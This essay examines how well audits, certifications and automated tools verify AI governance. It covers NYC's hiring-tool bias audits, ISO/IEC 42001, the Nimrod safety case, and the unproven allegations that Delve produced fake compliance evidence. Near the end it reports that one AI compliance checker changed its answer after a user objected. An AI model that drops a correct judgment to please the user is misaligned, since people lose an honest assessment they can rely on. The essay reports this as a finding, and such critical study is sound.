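Process audits can also run on software. The legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger examined the effects in *Technologies of Compliance* (2010). US companies and banks had broad legal duties to maintain adequate financial controls and manage their risks. Regulators left much of how to meet these duties to each company, on the theory that it knew its own business best. But many companies bought their methods from vendors of "governance, risk and compliance" software, already a market worth billions of dollars a year.

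Software can't apply a word like "adequate" without specific rules, so the vendor's programmers had to decide which transactions to record, which combinations to flag and where to set the thresholds. Bamberger argues that in making these decisions they were interpreting the law, which they had no legal authority to do. Their interpretations then applied at every company that bought the product. Managers saw the results on a screen, but they and their regulators could rarely see the choices behind them.

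Suppose a software vendor turns "adequate controls over payments" into a rule that no employee may both register a supplier and approve a payment to it of more than $10,000. An employee could then register a fake supplier and approve three payments of $9,000 to it, stealing $27,000 without breaking the rule. The software would report that the control is working, because it checks only whether anyone broke the rule. Someone who asked how an employee might steal from the company would probably have thought of splitting the payment.

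Bamberger also worried that software would draw attention to risks that people can count. Value at risk, which banks used widely before the 2008 financial crisis, shows why. A one-day value at risk of $10 million at the 99 percent level means the bank would lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in 100, according to its model. The figure doesn't indicate whether the loss on such a day would be $11 million or $1 billion. If the programmers estimated it using data from a few calm years, even the one-in-100 frequency is doubtful.

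A reviewer for the legal site Jotwell called Bamberger's article "essential reading" when much of the debate over the crisis assumed a few new institutions and rules would be enough. The article is just as relevant to AI compliance tools. Promptfoo's programmers interpreted MEASURE 3.3 when they assigned it two plugins, and every customer who runs the preset gets that interpretation. But the financial software Bamberger criticized checked approvals and controls inside companies, so the criticism applies to process checks too. If a questionnaire about the appeals office replaced Promptfoo's prompts, a vendor would still decide which answers are good enough.

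### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is probably the best-studied attempt to make companies audit their AI systems. The city passed it in 2021 and began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, the law bans employers from using automated tools for employment decisions unless the tools have had a bias audit and the employers give the required notices. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that an independent auditor must repeat the audit every year and the employer must post a summary online.

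This is a process requirement, since employers comply by hiring an auditor, publishing a summary and notifying candidates. Inside it, though, the city's rules put a measurement of outputs. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each racial, ethnic and sex group that the tool advances, and then

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

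Suppose a tool screens 700 applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic | 100 | 27 | 27% | 0.90 |
| Black | 200 | 42 | 21% | 0.70 |

Federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.70, and six more successful Black applicants would have raised it to 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish the 0.70 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

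The impact ratio is easy to calculate, but it doesn't show whether a tool measures what the job requires. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that this is one question under civil rights law for any screening device. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would score close to 1.00 for every large group.

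The rules also let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. In this example, two employers have severe disparities that disappear in the total:

| Data | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Employer 2 | 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.40 |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If two groups each have 100 applicants, and 50 in each group score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. An employer who interviews only the ten highest scorers could still end up with ten people from the same group.

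### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every published audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

Missing data made many of the other ratios hard to trust. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could move a result if all the applicants with missing data belonged to one group. With x such applicants, the limits on that group's selection rate are

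advanced / (applicants + x) and (advanced + x) / (applicants + x).

If 60 more people in the example had left their race blank, the true selection rate for Hispanic applicants could be anywhere from 27/160 to 87/160, and their impact ratio, published as 0.90, could be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.81. Where the audits gave enough information for this calculation, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation rests on an extreme assumption. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28 percent.

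Some audits barely examined the tool. About 16 percent of the reports used "test data", which the rules allow when there isn't enough data from real applicants. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results didn't measure the tool. Several employers' reports on tools from the vendor HireVue contained identical results, probably because data from different employers was pooled, so a reader couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the report. Another problem was that one auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

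Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their auditing company, Eticas, built to produce Local Law 144 audits, and report problems with data reliability and with the impact ratio itself. The calculation is standardized enough to suit automation, but the rules leave other parts of the audit to judgment. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, identify these as how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

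### Who complied?

Four months after enforcement began, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

The other 253 didn't necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different obligations, depending on how each describes its decisions. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool doesn't count, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They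 contacted the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports they collected were below 0.8. The 53 percent figure from Gerchick and colleagues is much higher partly because it counts every audit with at least one low ratio, and each audit contains many ratios. Publication bias may also have reduced the number of low ratios in the collected reports. Auditors said in interviews for a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer that doesn't post its audit risks a fine of up to $1,500 a day, but a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more.

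### The Comptroller's test calls

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 through June 2025. This audit examined a regulator's processes, and it was much more revealing than most of the bias audits.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff didn't assume this meant employers were complying, so they called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints. According to DLA Piper, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law.

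The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including doubts about auditors' independence. The department had a formal workbook for such investigations and could get technical help from another city agency, but it had mostly used neither. Checking only that the workbook existed would not have revealed this.

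The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It declined to research why so few people complain, to set up a way to find violations without complaints, or to fully investigate all the potential violations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but they report the department's objections as well as its promises.

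The core of the law doesn't appear to have changed since. In August, Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described the same annual audit, summary and notice. The city also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how such tools affect employees. The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, emphasized enforcing existing laws in a speech this fall, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). In November, the law firm WilmerHale told clients in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general, backed by more money and staff.

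Lawmakers disagree about whether to extend audits. A bill before the City Council would require third-party validation before companies could sell or deploy AI systems. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this could burden low-risk tools and act as a system of prior approval. By contrast, Connecticut's new law on hiring tools, effective October 2027, requires notices but not bias audits. Courts may still consider anti-bias testing as evidence.

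### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies often show customers an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence that they manage AI responsibly. The certificate covers the company's management system, not the behavior of any particular model. A certification body first reads the company's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow them. It normally returns each year and repeats the full assessment every three years.

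The company decides which parts of its business the system includes. It also states which of the standard's 38 listed controls it applies and justifies leaving out the rest. A buyer should ask for the certificate's scope and the list of applied controls, because the product on sale may fall outside both.

The standard doesn't set a pass rate for any model. If the housing authority were certified, its auditor would check that the authority had written criteria for testing the chatbot and had followed them. The chatbot passed its privacy test despite 12 disclosures in 200 replies. The auditor could reasonably conclude that the process had worked as written, or might question how the authority chose the threshold. A tenant couldn't learn about the 12 disclosures from the certificate, and the chatbot's supplier could change the model a week after the audit.

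This limits what the certificate means, but it is not a fault in the standard. For a clause such as MEASURE 1.2, a buyer needs evidence that people reviewed the metrics and acted on their findings. A certification audit can supply some of that evidence, but it is poor evidence that the chatbot won't reveal secrets.

### Auditing in layers

Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, propose to combine process audits with tests of performance. They divide the work into three layers. A governance audit examines the organization that develops the model, a model audit examines the model before others build on it, and an application audit examines a product based on it. They add that the organizations building products could also undergo governance audits, as the housing authority would in this example:

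| Layer | What the auditor might ask | Evidence | What it would miss alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Who can delay a release, and has anyone done so? | Records, interviews, past decisions | A chatbot that leaks despite good procedures |
| Model | How often does the model disclose private details? | Output tests | The authority's own tools and instructions |
| Application | Can an impostor redirect a tenant's statement? | Tests of the whole chatbot, complaints | Why nobody fixed the problem earlier |

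Mökander and colleagues argue that the layers give effective assurance only when auditors coordinate them. Suppose a model audit finds that the chatbot's underlying model makes more mistakes in Spanish. The application auditor can then test the authority's chatbot in Spanish, and the governance auditor can ask whether the authority knew about the weakness and who decided to accept it. If each auditor files a separate report, the authority may end up with no one responsible for the Spanish-speaking tenants.

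Coordination will be hard. The authority didn't build the model, and its supplier may refuse to share audit findings or share only a summary. Few small organizations could pay for all three layers. Disagreement between layers is still useful. If the records show that staff fixed a leak in March and the tests still find it in April, an auditor knows to investigate that fix.

### Do audits change what organizations do?

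The evidence from New York is thin. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers avoided the tools because of the law, even without enforcement. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. This change in conduct helps applicants only if the people who replaced the software were less biased. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination.

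Studies of other fields are more encouraging. In Gujarat, plants polluted less after researchers changed who chose, paid and checked their auditors. In California, the workplace safety agency randomly selected some companies in hazardous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compares them with similar companies that weren't selected, and reports that injury rates fell by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent. The inspectors could enter workplaces and impose fines, while most AI auditors can do neither.

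Output tests can change conduct too. In 2018, researchers published error rates for three companies' facial analysis software, which was much worse at classifying the gender of darker-skinned women than that of lighter-skinned men. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested the companies' updated products and found that errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Two companies that the original audit hadn't named had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 percent for that group. The three companies might have improved anyway, but publicity seems likely to have contributed. The researchers chose which companies to test and published the results without asking them, whereas a company that buys a compliance tool decides for itself whether to run the tests and publish the results.

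### Failures in common

Process audits share several failures with output tests. Both can replace a requirement with something easier to record, such as a chatbot's refusal to phone a plumber or a signature in a log. The organization usually chooses and pays the examiner in both cases. It can also prepare, by adding a line to the chatbot's instructions before a test or tidying its files before an audit. A narrow result from either can also become a broad claim. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study showing that hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

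Other failures affect only one method. A process auditor can finish an audit without seeing the chatbot misbehave, while a tester would have found the leak in an afternoon. Records are also confidential more often than prompts, so outsiders can seldom repeat a process audit. But only a process auditor can find out whether an officer reads appeals. To do so, the auditor has to look beyond the documents the organization prepared, as the Comptroller's staff did when they made phone calls.

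## Does a passed test make people too confident?

A weak test or audit can waste money without misleading anyone. When it does mislead someone, one way to express the false assurance is as a difference:

false assurance = rise in a person's confidence − rise that the evidence justifies.

Suppose the housing authority's director thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the appeals process works, sees a pass for MEASURE 3.3, and becomes 80 percent sure. With the pass rates of 80 and 60 percent assumed earlier, the director should be only about 36 percent sure. The pass justifies about 6 points of the 50-point increase, and the other 44 are false assurance. A director who was 80 percent sure before the scan may also be overconfident, but the scan didn't cause it.

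Marks, an experienced consultant, describes managers who see a passing result and assume the organization has dealt with the risk. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but it matches the director's mistake.

### Tests that can't reveal the problem

Safety researchers Andrew Rae and Robert Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that makes people more confident even though it couldn't have revealed a problem. Not every misleading test is blind in this sense, as three of the housing authority's tests show.

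| Test | Conclusion someone draws | Could the test have shown that the conclusion was wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to phone a plumber | Tenants can appeal decisions | No, because the score would be the same with the appeals office closed |
| 200 privacy prompts, with a grader that misses a quarter of disclosures | The chatbot keeps tenants' debts private | Yes, though it would miss some failures |
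| Attempts to run commands on the database | The whole system is secure | In part, but not if the weakness is a stolen password |

The plumber prompts are blind only to the appeals process. They are still useful for finding out whether the chatbot makes false promises.

Without running the tests, the authority can work out whether they would detect an organizational failure. For example, its staff can imagine that nobody has opened the appeals mailbox for a year and ask which scores would fall. If none would, a pass is no reason for confidence in the appeals process.

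Extra effort can make a test more misleading if the test can't detect what it is meant to check. Safety analysts often estimate how likely an accident is. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) write that using experts, combining several opinions and following a formal technique all increase confidence in the analysis. They ask when such judgments are valid. A company could similarly run the plumber prompts every night and have five models vote on the grades. Its report would look more rigorous but contain no more information about appeals.

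### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance plane caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refueling and touched a hot pipe. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider reasons for the loss in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

British regulations had required a "safety case" for military aircraft since 2002. It was meant to identify hazards that could destroy the aircraft, assess them and reduce the risk. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a Ministry of Defence team did the third. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser.

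According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards in the Nimrod safety case "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", and the fire hazard was among them. At meetings in 2004, it gave QinetiQ and the Ministry of Defence's team the impression that it had finished the work. QinetiQ signed off without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's team later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

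The safety case method could have revealed the danger, and the files listed the hazard as unresolved. The false assurance came from people who accepted that the document was complete without reading it. Many of those involved had already assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

BAE Systems acknowledged failings in how it applied its own procedures, accepted full responsibility for them and apologized, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*.

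Haddon-Cave (2017), by then a judge, returned to the subject in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. He said the safety case had taken four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds, but no one at the Nimrods' home base had helped write it and very few people there knew it existed. Auditors of military safety cases tended to examine the process and not the substance, and Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety".

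Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, and he recommended shorter ones, written in-house with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. His review started from an accident, so it can't show how often safety cases mislead people or how many accidents they have prevented.

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety. He evidently thought a document's title could affect how people read it.

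### From a pass to too much confidence

Surveys and experiments in other fields suggest that labels can make people too confident. The Pew Research Center found in 2014 that 52 percent of US internet users wrongly believed that a company with a privacy policy keeps all the information it collects confidential. A privacy policy may say that the company sells the data. The name "privacy policy" seems a likely reason for the mistake, though the survey doesn't prove it.

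In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg and colleagues had people rate good and bad explanations of psychological findings, and added irrelevant facts about the brain to some of the explanations. The irrelevant facts made bad explanations more satisfying to laypeople and to students in a neuroscience class, but not to experts. A clause number might likewise impress a manager more than an engineer who knows which prompts were used to test that clause.

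A researcher could test this by showing 200 managers the same results, labeled "Excessive agency: 100 percent" for half of them and "MEASURE 3.3: 100 percent" for the other half. Each manager would then estimate the chance that the organization handles appeals properly. If the second group gave higher estimates, that would confirm that the clause's name leads managers to read the score as a measure of what the clause requires.

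Averages can raise confidence in another way, by hiding a bad result among good ones. Suppose 19 clauses score 96 percent and one scores 20 percent. The average is

(19 × 96 + 20) / 20 = 92.2 percent,

which is above a threshold of 90. To confirm that this misleads people, a researcher could show some managers only the average and others all 20 scores, then ask whether they would release the system. More approvals in the group that saw only the average would be good evidence. In BNP Paribas's small trial of its VERA dashboard, readers did worse at counting benchmarks once the dashboard had grouped them, but the trial didn't measure confidence.

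Readers may also take a missing result for a good one. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied a related mistake in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students in a simulated flight task watched gauges, and some had a computer aid that usually alerted them when they needed to act. When the aid failed to give an alert, the students who had it responded correctly to 59 percent of events, compared with 97 percent of the same events for students without it. Everyone could see the gauges, but those with the aid seem to have relied on its alerts to notice problems.

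A compliance manager has more time than a pilot, so the effect of a missing row may be smaller. A researcher could easily measure the effect by showing managers a Promptfoo report, which has no row for MEASURE 1.3, and asking whether anyone independent had assessed the system. The correct answer is that the report doesn't cover it. If many managers answered yes, that would suggest they treat untested clauses as passed.

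The most serious possibility is that an organization spends less on the process itself. *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) found a comparable effect in climate policy. Across six experiments, including one with people involved in policymaking, support for a carbon tax fell when participants could also choose a cheap measure that enrolled households in green energy by default. The effect disappeared when the researchers told participants how little the default would achieve. This is encouraging because organizations could also state in a compliance report how little a scan covers. But the experiments measured support for policies, and organizations may make budget decisions differently.

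To confirm displacement, a researcher would need records from organizations before and after they bought a scanning tool, and from similar organizations that didn't buy one. Suppose staff at the buyers spend an average of 400 hours a year on appeals and reviews before the purchase and 250 afterwards. At the other organizations, the average falls from 400 to 360 over the same period. The estimated effect of the tool is

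(250 − 400) − (360 − 400) = −110 hours.

Those hours might have been spent in pointless meetings, so the researcher should also check whether tenants still get wrong bills corrected. A positive estimate would suggest that scans encourage governance work.

None of these studies involved people reading a scan labeled with governance clauses, so they can't show how much false assurance such scans create or whether the scans displace governance work. Misreading labels and misreading missing rows seem the most likely of the four effects, since they require only a hurried reader. Displacement is less certain because a manager also has to act on the mistake.

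### The accusations against Delve

Compliance software can also prepare evidence about an organization's processes. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells such software to companies that want to prove they protect data properly. Inc. reports that Delve promised to use AI agents to get customers through compliance certification in days instead of weeks or months. Its customers seek documents such as a SOC 2 report, which presents an independent accountant's examination of a company's controls over its customers' data.

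In March 2026, an anonymous writer using the name DeepDelver alleged that the company Delve produced fake evidence, generated auditors' conclusions for them and skipped major requirements while telling clients they were fully compliant (*Delve*, 2026). The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the writer was a former client and that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. The founders deny the allegations, and Corporate Compliance Insights describes them as unproven.

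In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve says that it doesn't issue compliance reports, and that licensed auditors independently test a customer's controls and write the final report. Delve supplies prepared policies and board meeting minutes, but calls them templates that customers must review and change. It adds that other compliance platforms do the same.

The company's chief executive, Kaushik, later gave a longer answer in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. Kaushik blames a targeted cyberattack and a smear campaign based on fabricated claims and data taken out of context, but also writes that Delve "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to" as it grew. The company has removed some audit firms from its network, offered customers free repeat audits and halted automation that interacts with audits.

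The accusations are unproven, so they aren't evidence that any customer received a baseless report. But the templates create a risk even if Delve's account is accurate. A company that signs prepared minutes for a board meeting that never took place has false evidence of oversight, whatever the vendor intended. Delve now says it is making the purpose of its templates "unambiguously clear", which suggests that some customers could have misunderstood it.

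Accountants had raised wider concerns the month before in the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. Several warned that vendors' promises of speed pressure auditors to cut corners. One said that five reports from the same source could be identical apart from the client's logo. A poor report can falsely reassure the company that bought it, leaving it unaware of its own security gaps. These accountants compete with the faster firms, so they have an interest in criticizing them. They concede that the tools save work by collecting evidence directly from a client's systems, and the vendors argue that they make SOC 2 more accessible.

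*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Benjamin Edelman, 2011) compared websites that displayed a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe with sites that didn't, and found that the certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. Edelman argued that TRUSTe did little checking, so its seal attracted sites that needed to look better than they were. A compliance preset that most chatbots pass could attract companies with the same motive. A researcher could test this by comparing the appeals processes of companies that advertise a pass with those of companies that don't.

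### When is a cheap test better than nothing?

Many organizations have no independent reviewer or appeals office and no budget for either, so the alternative to a scan may be no check at all. With a testing tool, a manager could find out in an afternoon that a chatbot discloses tenants' debts. If the tool's report cites clause numbers, it might also be the manager's first contact with the NIST framework, and might lead them to ask who handles appeals.

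This is a good argument if the scan doesn't replace something better. Suppose a scan costs $2,000 and has a 20 percent chance of finding a fault that would have cost the housing authority $50,000. Its expected benefit is $10,000, or $8,000 after costs. Suppose also that a proper review of the appeals process would be worth $40,000 after its own costs. If p is the chance that a pass leads the authority to cancel the review, the scan is worth buying when

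8,000 > p × 40,000,

which means when p is below 20 percent. For an authority that would never have held the review, p is zero and the scan is clearly better than nothing. For one that has already set money aside for a review, the director's reaction to a pass matters a great deal.

The calculation also assumes that the scan can find a fault that matters and that someone will fix it. Neither depends on the clause label. The authority's privacy test would have found the same 12 disclosures without clause numbers in its report. To keep p low, the report should name the behavior that was tested and leave MEASURE 3.3 open, and funding for the scan shouldn't come from the appeals budget.

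Whether the scan starts a governance program depends on what the authority does next. The director could name an appeals officer when ordering the first scan and set a date for the officer's first report. If the authority has run 12 monthly scans a year later and still has nobody reading appeals, the scans haven't started a program.

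## How much of a process requirement can a machine check?

The chatbot's replies won't show whether anyone at the housing authority has opened an appeal in the past year, but the appeals log might. A program could search the log every night for appeals that have waited more than 14 days and send the list to the director. This is a record check, an automated comparison of an organization's records with a rule. Like an output test, it runs without a person and either passes or fails, but it uses evidence from the office that MEASURE 3.3 is about.

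NIST distinguishes three methods of security assessment: interviewing people, examining documents or activities, and testing, which means exercising a mechanism or activity and comparing the result with what should happen. Sending prompts to a chatbot is testing, and a record check automates part of an examination. Software can also test an activity directly, for example by submitting an invented appeal every month and timing the reply, much as the New York State Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline by calling it.

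### Rules over records

Record checks work best on facts that staff or software have already entered in fixed fields. An organization that builds software usually has several sources of these:

- Tickets, the entries in a task tracker, have an owner, an opening date and a closing date.
- Sign-offs record who approved a release and when.
- Code history lists who changed each part of the program.
- Complaint logs hold dates, decisions and reasons.

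MEASURE 1.3 accepts internal reviewers who weren't front-line developers. To check this, let A be the set of people who changed the chatbot's code or instructions in the past year, and R the set of people who signed the review. The check passes if

R \ A ≠ ∅,

meaning that at least one reviewer isn't among the authors. Suppose Ana and Ben changed the code, and Ben and Dev signed the review. Dev's signature makes the check pass. But Dev may have designed the chatbot without ever touching the code, or may report to Ana, and the rule covers neither possibility.

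### AspisAI's eleven determinations

Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues (2026), in *AspisAI*, describe a rule engine for cybersecurity and privacy standards. It has no AI rules yet, but the same design could handle process clauses. The researchers encoded 26 requirements from ISO/IEC 27001 (an information security standard), NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme and the EU's data protection law. Each rule is a list of conditions, and each condition names a field, a comparison and an expected value. If the evidence meets k of n conditions,

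score = k / n,

and the verdict is "compliant" when k = n, "non-compliant" when k = 0, and "partial" otherwise.

One rule requires encryption of stored data, encryption of data in transit, and encryption coverage of at least 95 percent. The evidence met the first two conditions, but coverage was only 85 percent because one database was waiting for an upgrade. The engine returned "partial", a score of 0.667, and the name of the field that fell short, so an engineer would know what to fix.

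But "partial" is a very broad verdict. A rule for appeals might have three conditions: the authority has a mailbox, publishes its address and decides every appeal within 14 days. An authority that never opens the mailbox would meet the first two and also score 0.667.

The researchers tested the engine on an invented energy company. It made eleven determinations, eight "compliant" and three "partial". All eleven matched the expected answers, and the engine found all three gaps the researchers had planted. They also ran it on outside data about Prometheus, an open-source software project, which met eight of ten controls. The engine flagged unsigned releases and unresolved vulnerabilities in software that Prometheus depends on.

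Adversarial probes, which are inputs designed to expose weaknesses, revealed two defects. In numeric comparisons, the engine doesn't distinguish missing evidence from evidence that falls short. It would therefore treat a missing review date like a review 400 days ago, though the remedies differ. The engine also accepts whatever an organization declares, so an employee can enter "approved" for a policy without proof. This is the more serious defect for process clauses, because an organization may have little evidence that a review took place except its own statement.

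Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues acknowledge that one person wrote the rules, the evidence and the expected answers, so the perfect agreement partly reflects shared assumptions. They also acknowledge that finding planted gaps doesn't show that the engine would find gaps nobody had thought of. They consider eleven determinations far too few for statistical conclusions. Even if these had been independent random cases, eleven correct answers would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 24 percent.

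### A common format for the evidence

*Policy Cards* (2025) points out that governance frameworks define what information must exist but not how to store it in a form that software can read. In cybersecurity, NIST has addressed this problem with the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a set of file formats for requirements, plans and results.

OSCAL can describe policies and processes as well as machines, because NIST's *Layers and Models* defines a component as anything that can satisfy a control. OSCAL also has a format for linking the controls of different frameworks, with labels such as "equivalent-to", "intersects-with" and "no-relationship". A compliance vendor could use these labels in its own mapping. For example, "no-relationship" would be the accurate label for the link between requests to phone a plumber and MEASURE 3.3.

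The results file described in NIST's *OSCAL Assessment Layer* has places for much of what a reader needs to judge a pass: the assessors, the controls they reviewed, the parts of the system they examined, their attestations and findings, and the date when the results should expire.

*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) adds 16 properties to OSCAL for AI systems, including the reason for a threshold and a reference to any consultation behind it. The researchers tried the format on a medical imaging system and a credit-scoring model. The credit data failed a check for age disparity, with a ratio of 0.286 against a minimum of 0.50, and the software opened a task to fix it.

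A program can confirm that someone has entered a reason for a threshold, but that check doesn't establish whether 0.50 is an acceptable minimum for age when the minimum for gender is 0.80. The paper also contains errors that a format check wouldn't catch. It reports a gender ratio of 0.818, which passes, but the group rates it gives have a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. It doesn't explain the difference. Its table of frameworks also links human oversight to GOVERN 6.3, a NIST subcategory that doesn't exist.

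Software could catch a wrong clause number by comparing it with an official catalog. *Charting the Course for NIST OSCAL* (Iorga and Nguyen, 2025) lists the NIST documents available in the OSCAL format, and the AI RMF isn't among them. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues also leave out organizational requirements such as those in Article 17 of the EU AI Act. Cilla Ugarte founded the company that develops the software.

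NIST's *Open Security Controls Assessment Language* claims that automation can cut audits from months to minutes. That's plausible for collecting and comparing files, but experience at FedRAMP, the US program that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, suggests that people still have a lot to do. After a pilot of automated checks that ended in March, FedRAMP (2026) reported that reviews went faster when assessors had inspected the code behind the checks. The assessors were also unsure how deep and broad their testing had to be.

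### Language models that read the documents

Many process records are prose, which fixed rules handle badly. A language model can read a 30-page review and judge whether it meets a clause. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely such judgments match those of legal experts.

Researchers had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. Each excerpt concerned one of five articles of the EU AI Act. Three people with legal training rated each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely), and ten language models then did the same.

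Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings were closest to the experts'. They matched the experts' median rating on 60 percent of the excerpts and were within one point on all but seven. Its weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.863. The lowest kappa was 0.624, for o3 mini, which rated 54.2 percent of the excerpts too high and 1.7 percent too low. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh made it less prone to rate excerpts too high but also reduced its overall agreement with the experts.

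The experts disagreed among themselves too. Their agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and one excerpt on credit scoring got ratings of 1, 5 and 5. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, but they would still have access only to the documents. Because the systems were fictional, the study couldn't test whether a model would notice a false account of a company's oversight. Marino and colleagues also warn that developers could write their documentation to get a favorable assessment from the model.

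Public compliance checkers have more basic problems. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) assesses 12 tools chosen from an initial 45. The researchers described six AI systems to each of the eight tools that use questionnaires, which produced 48 reports. They also recorded which of 18 articles each of the 12 tools covered.

| What the articles concern | Tools that cover them |
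|---|---|
| Prohibited uses; classification as high-risk (Articles 5 and 6) | 10 of 12 each |
| Risk management, data, records, human oversight, accuracy and related duties (Articles 9 to 15) | 4 or 5 of 12 each |
| Assessing effects on fundamental rights (Article 27) | 3 of 12 |

The tools were much better at identifying which rules might apply to a company than at checking whether the company followed them. Some also misclassified systems. One questionnaire treated all real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban concerns police use in public places. A chatbot using GPT-4o classified a system as prohibited, but the same chatbot using GPT-5 correctly classified that system as high-risk. In another conversation, a checker changed its answer after the user objected.

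None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. Tao and colleagues warn that relying on the tools may create "a false sense of compliance". Their study gives no overall error rate because they didn't establish a definitive legal answer for every case.

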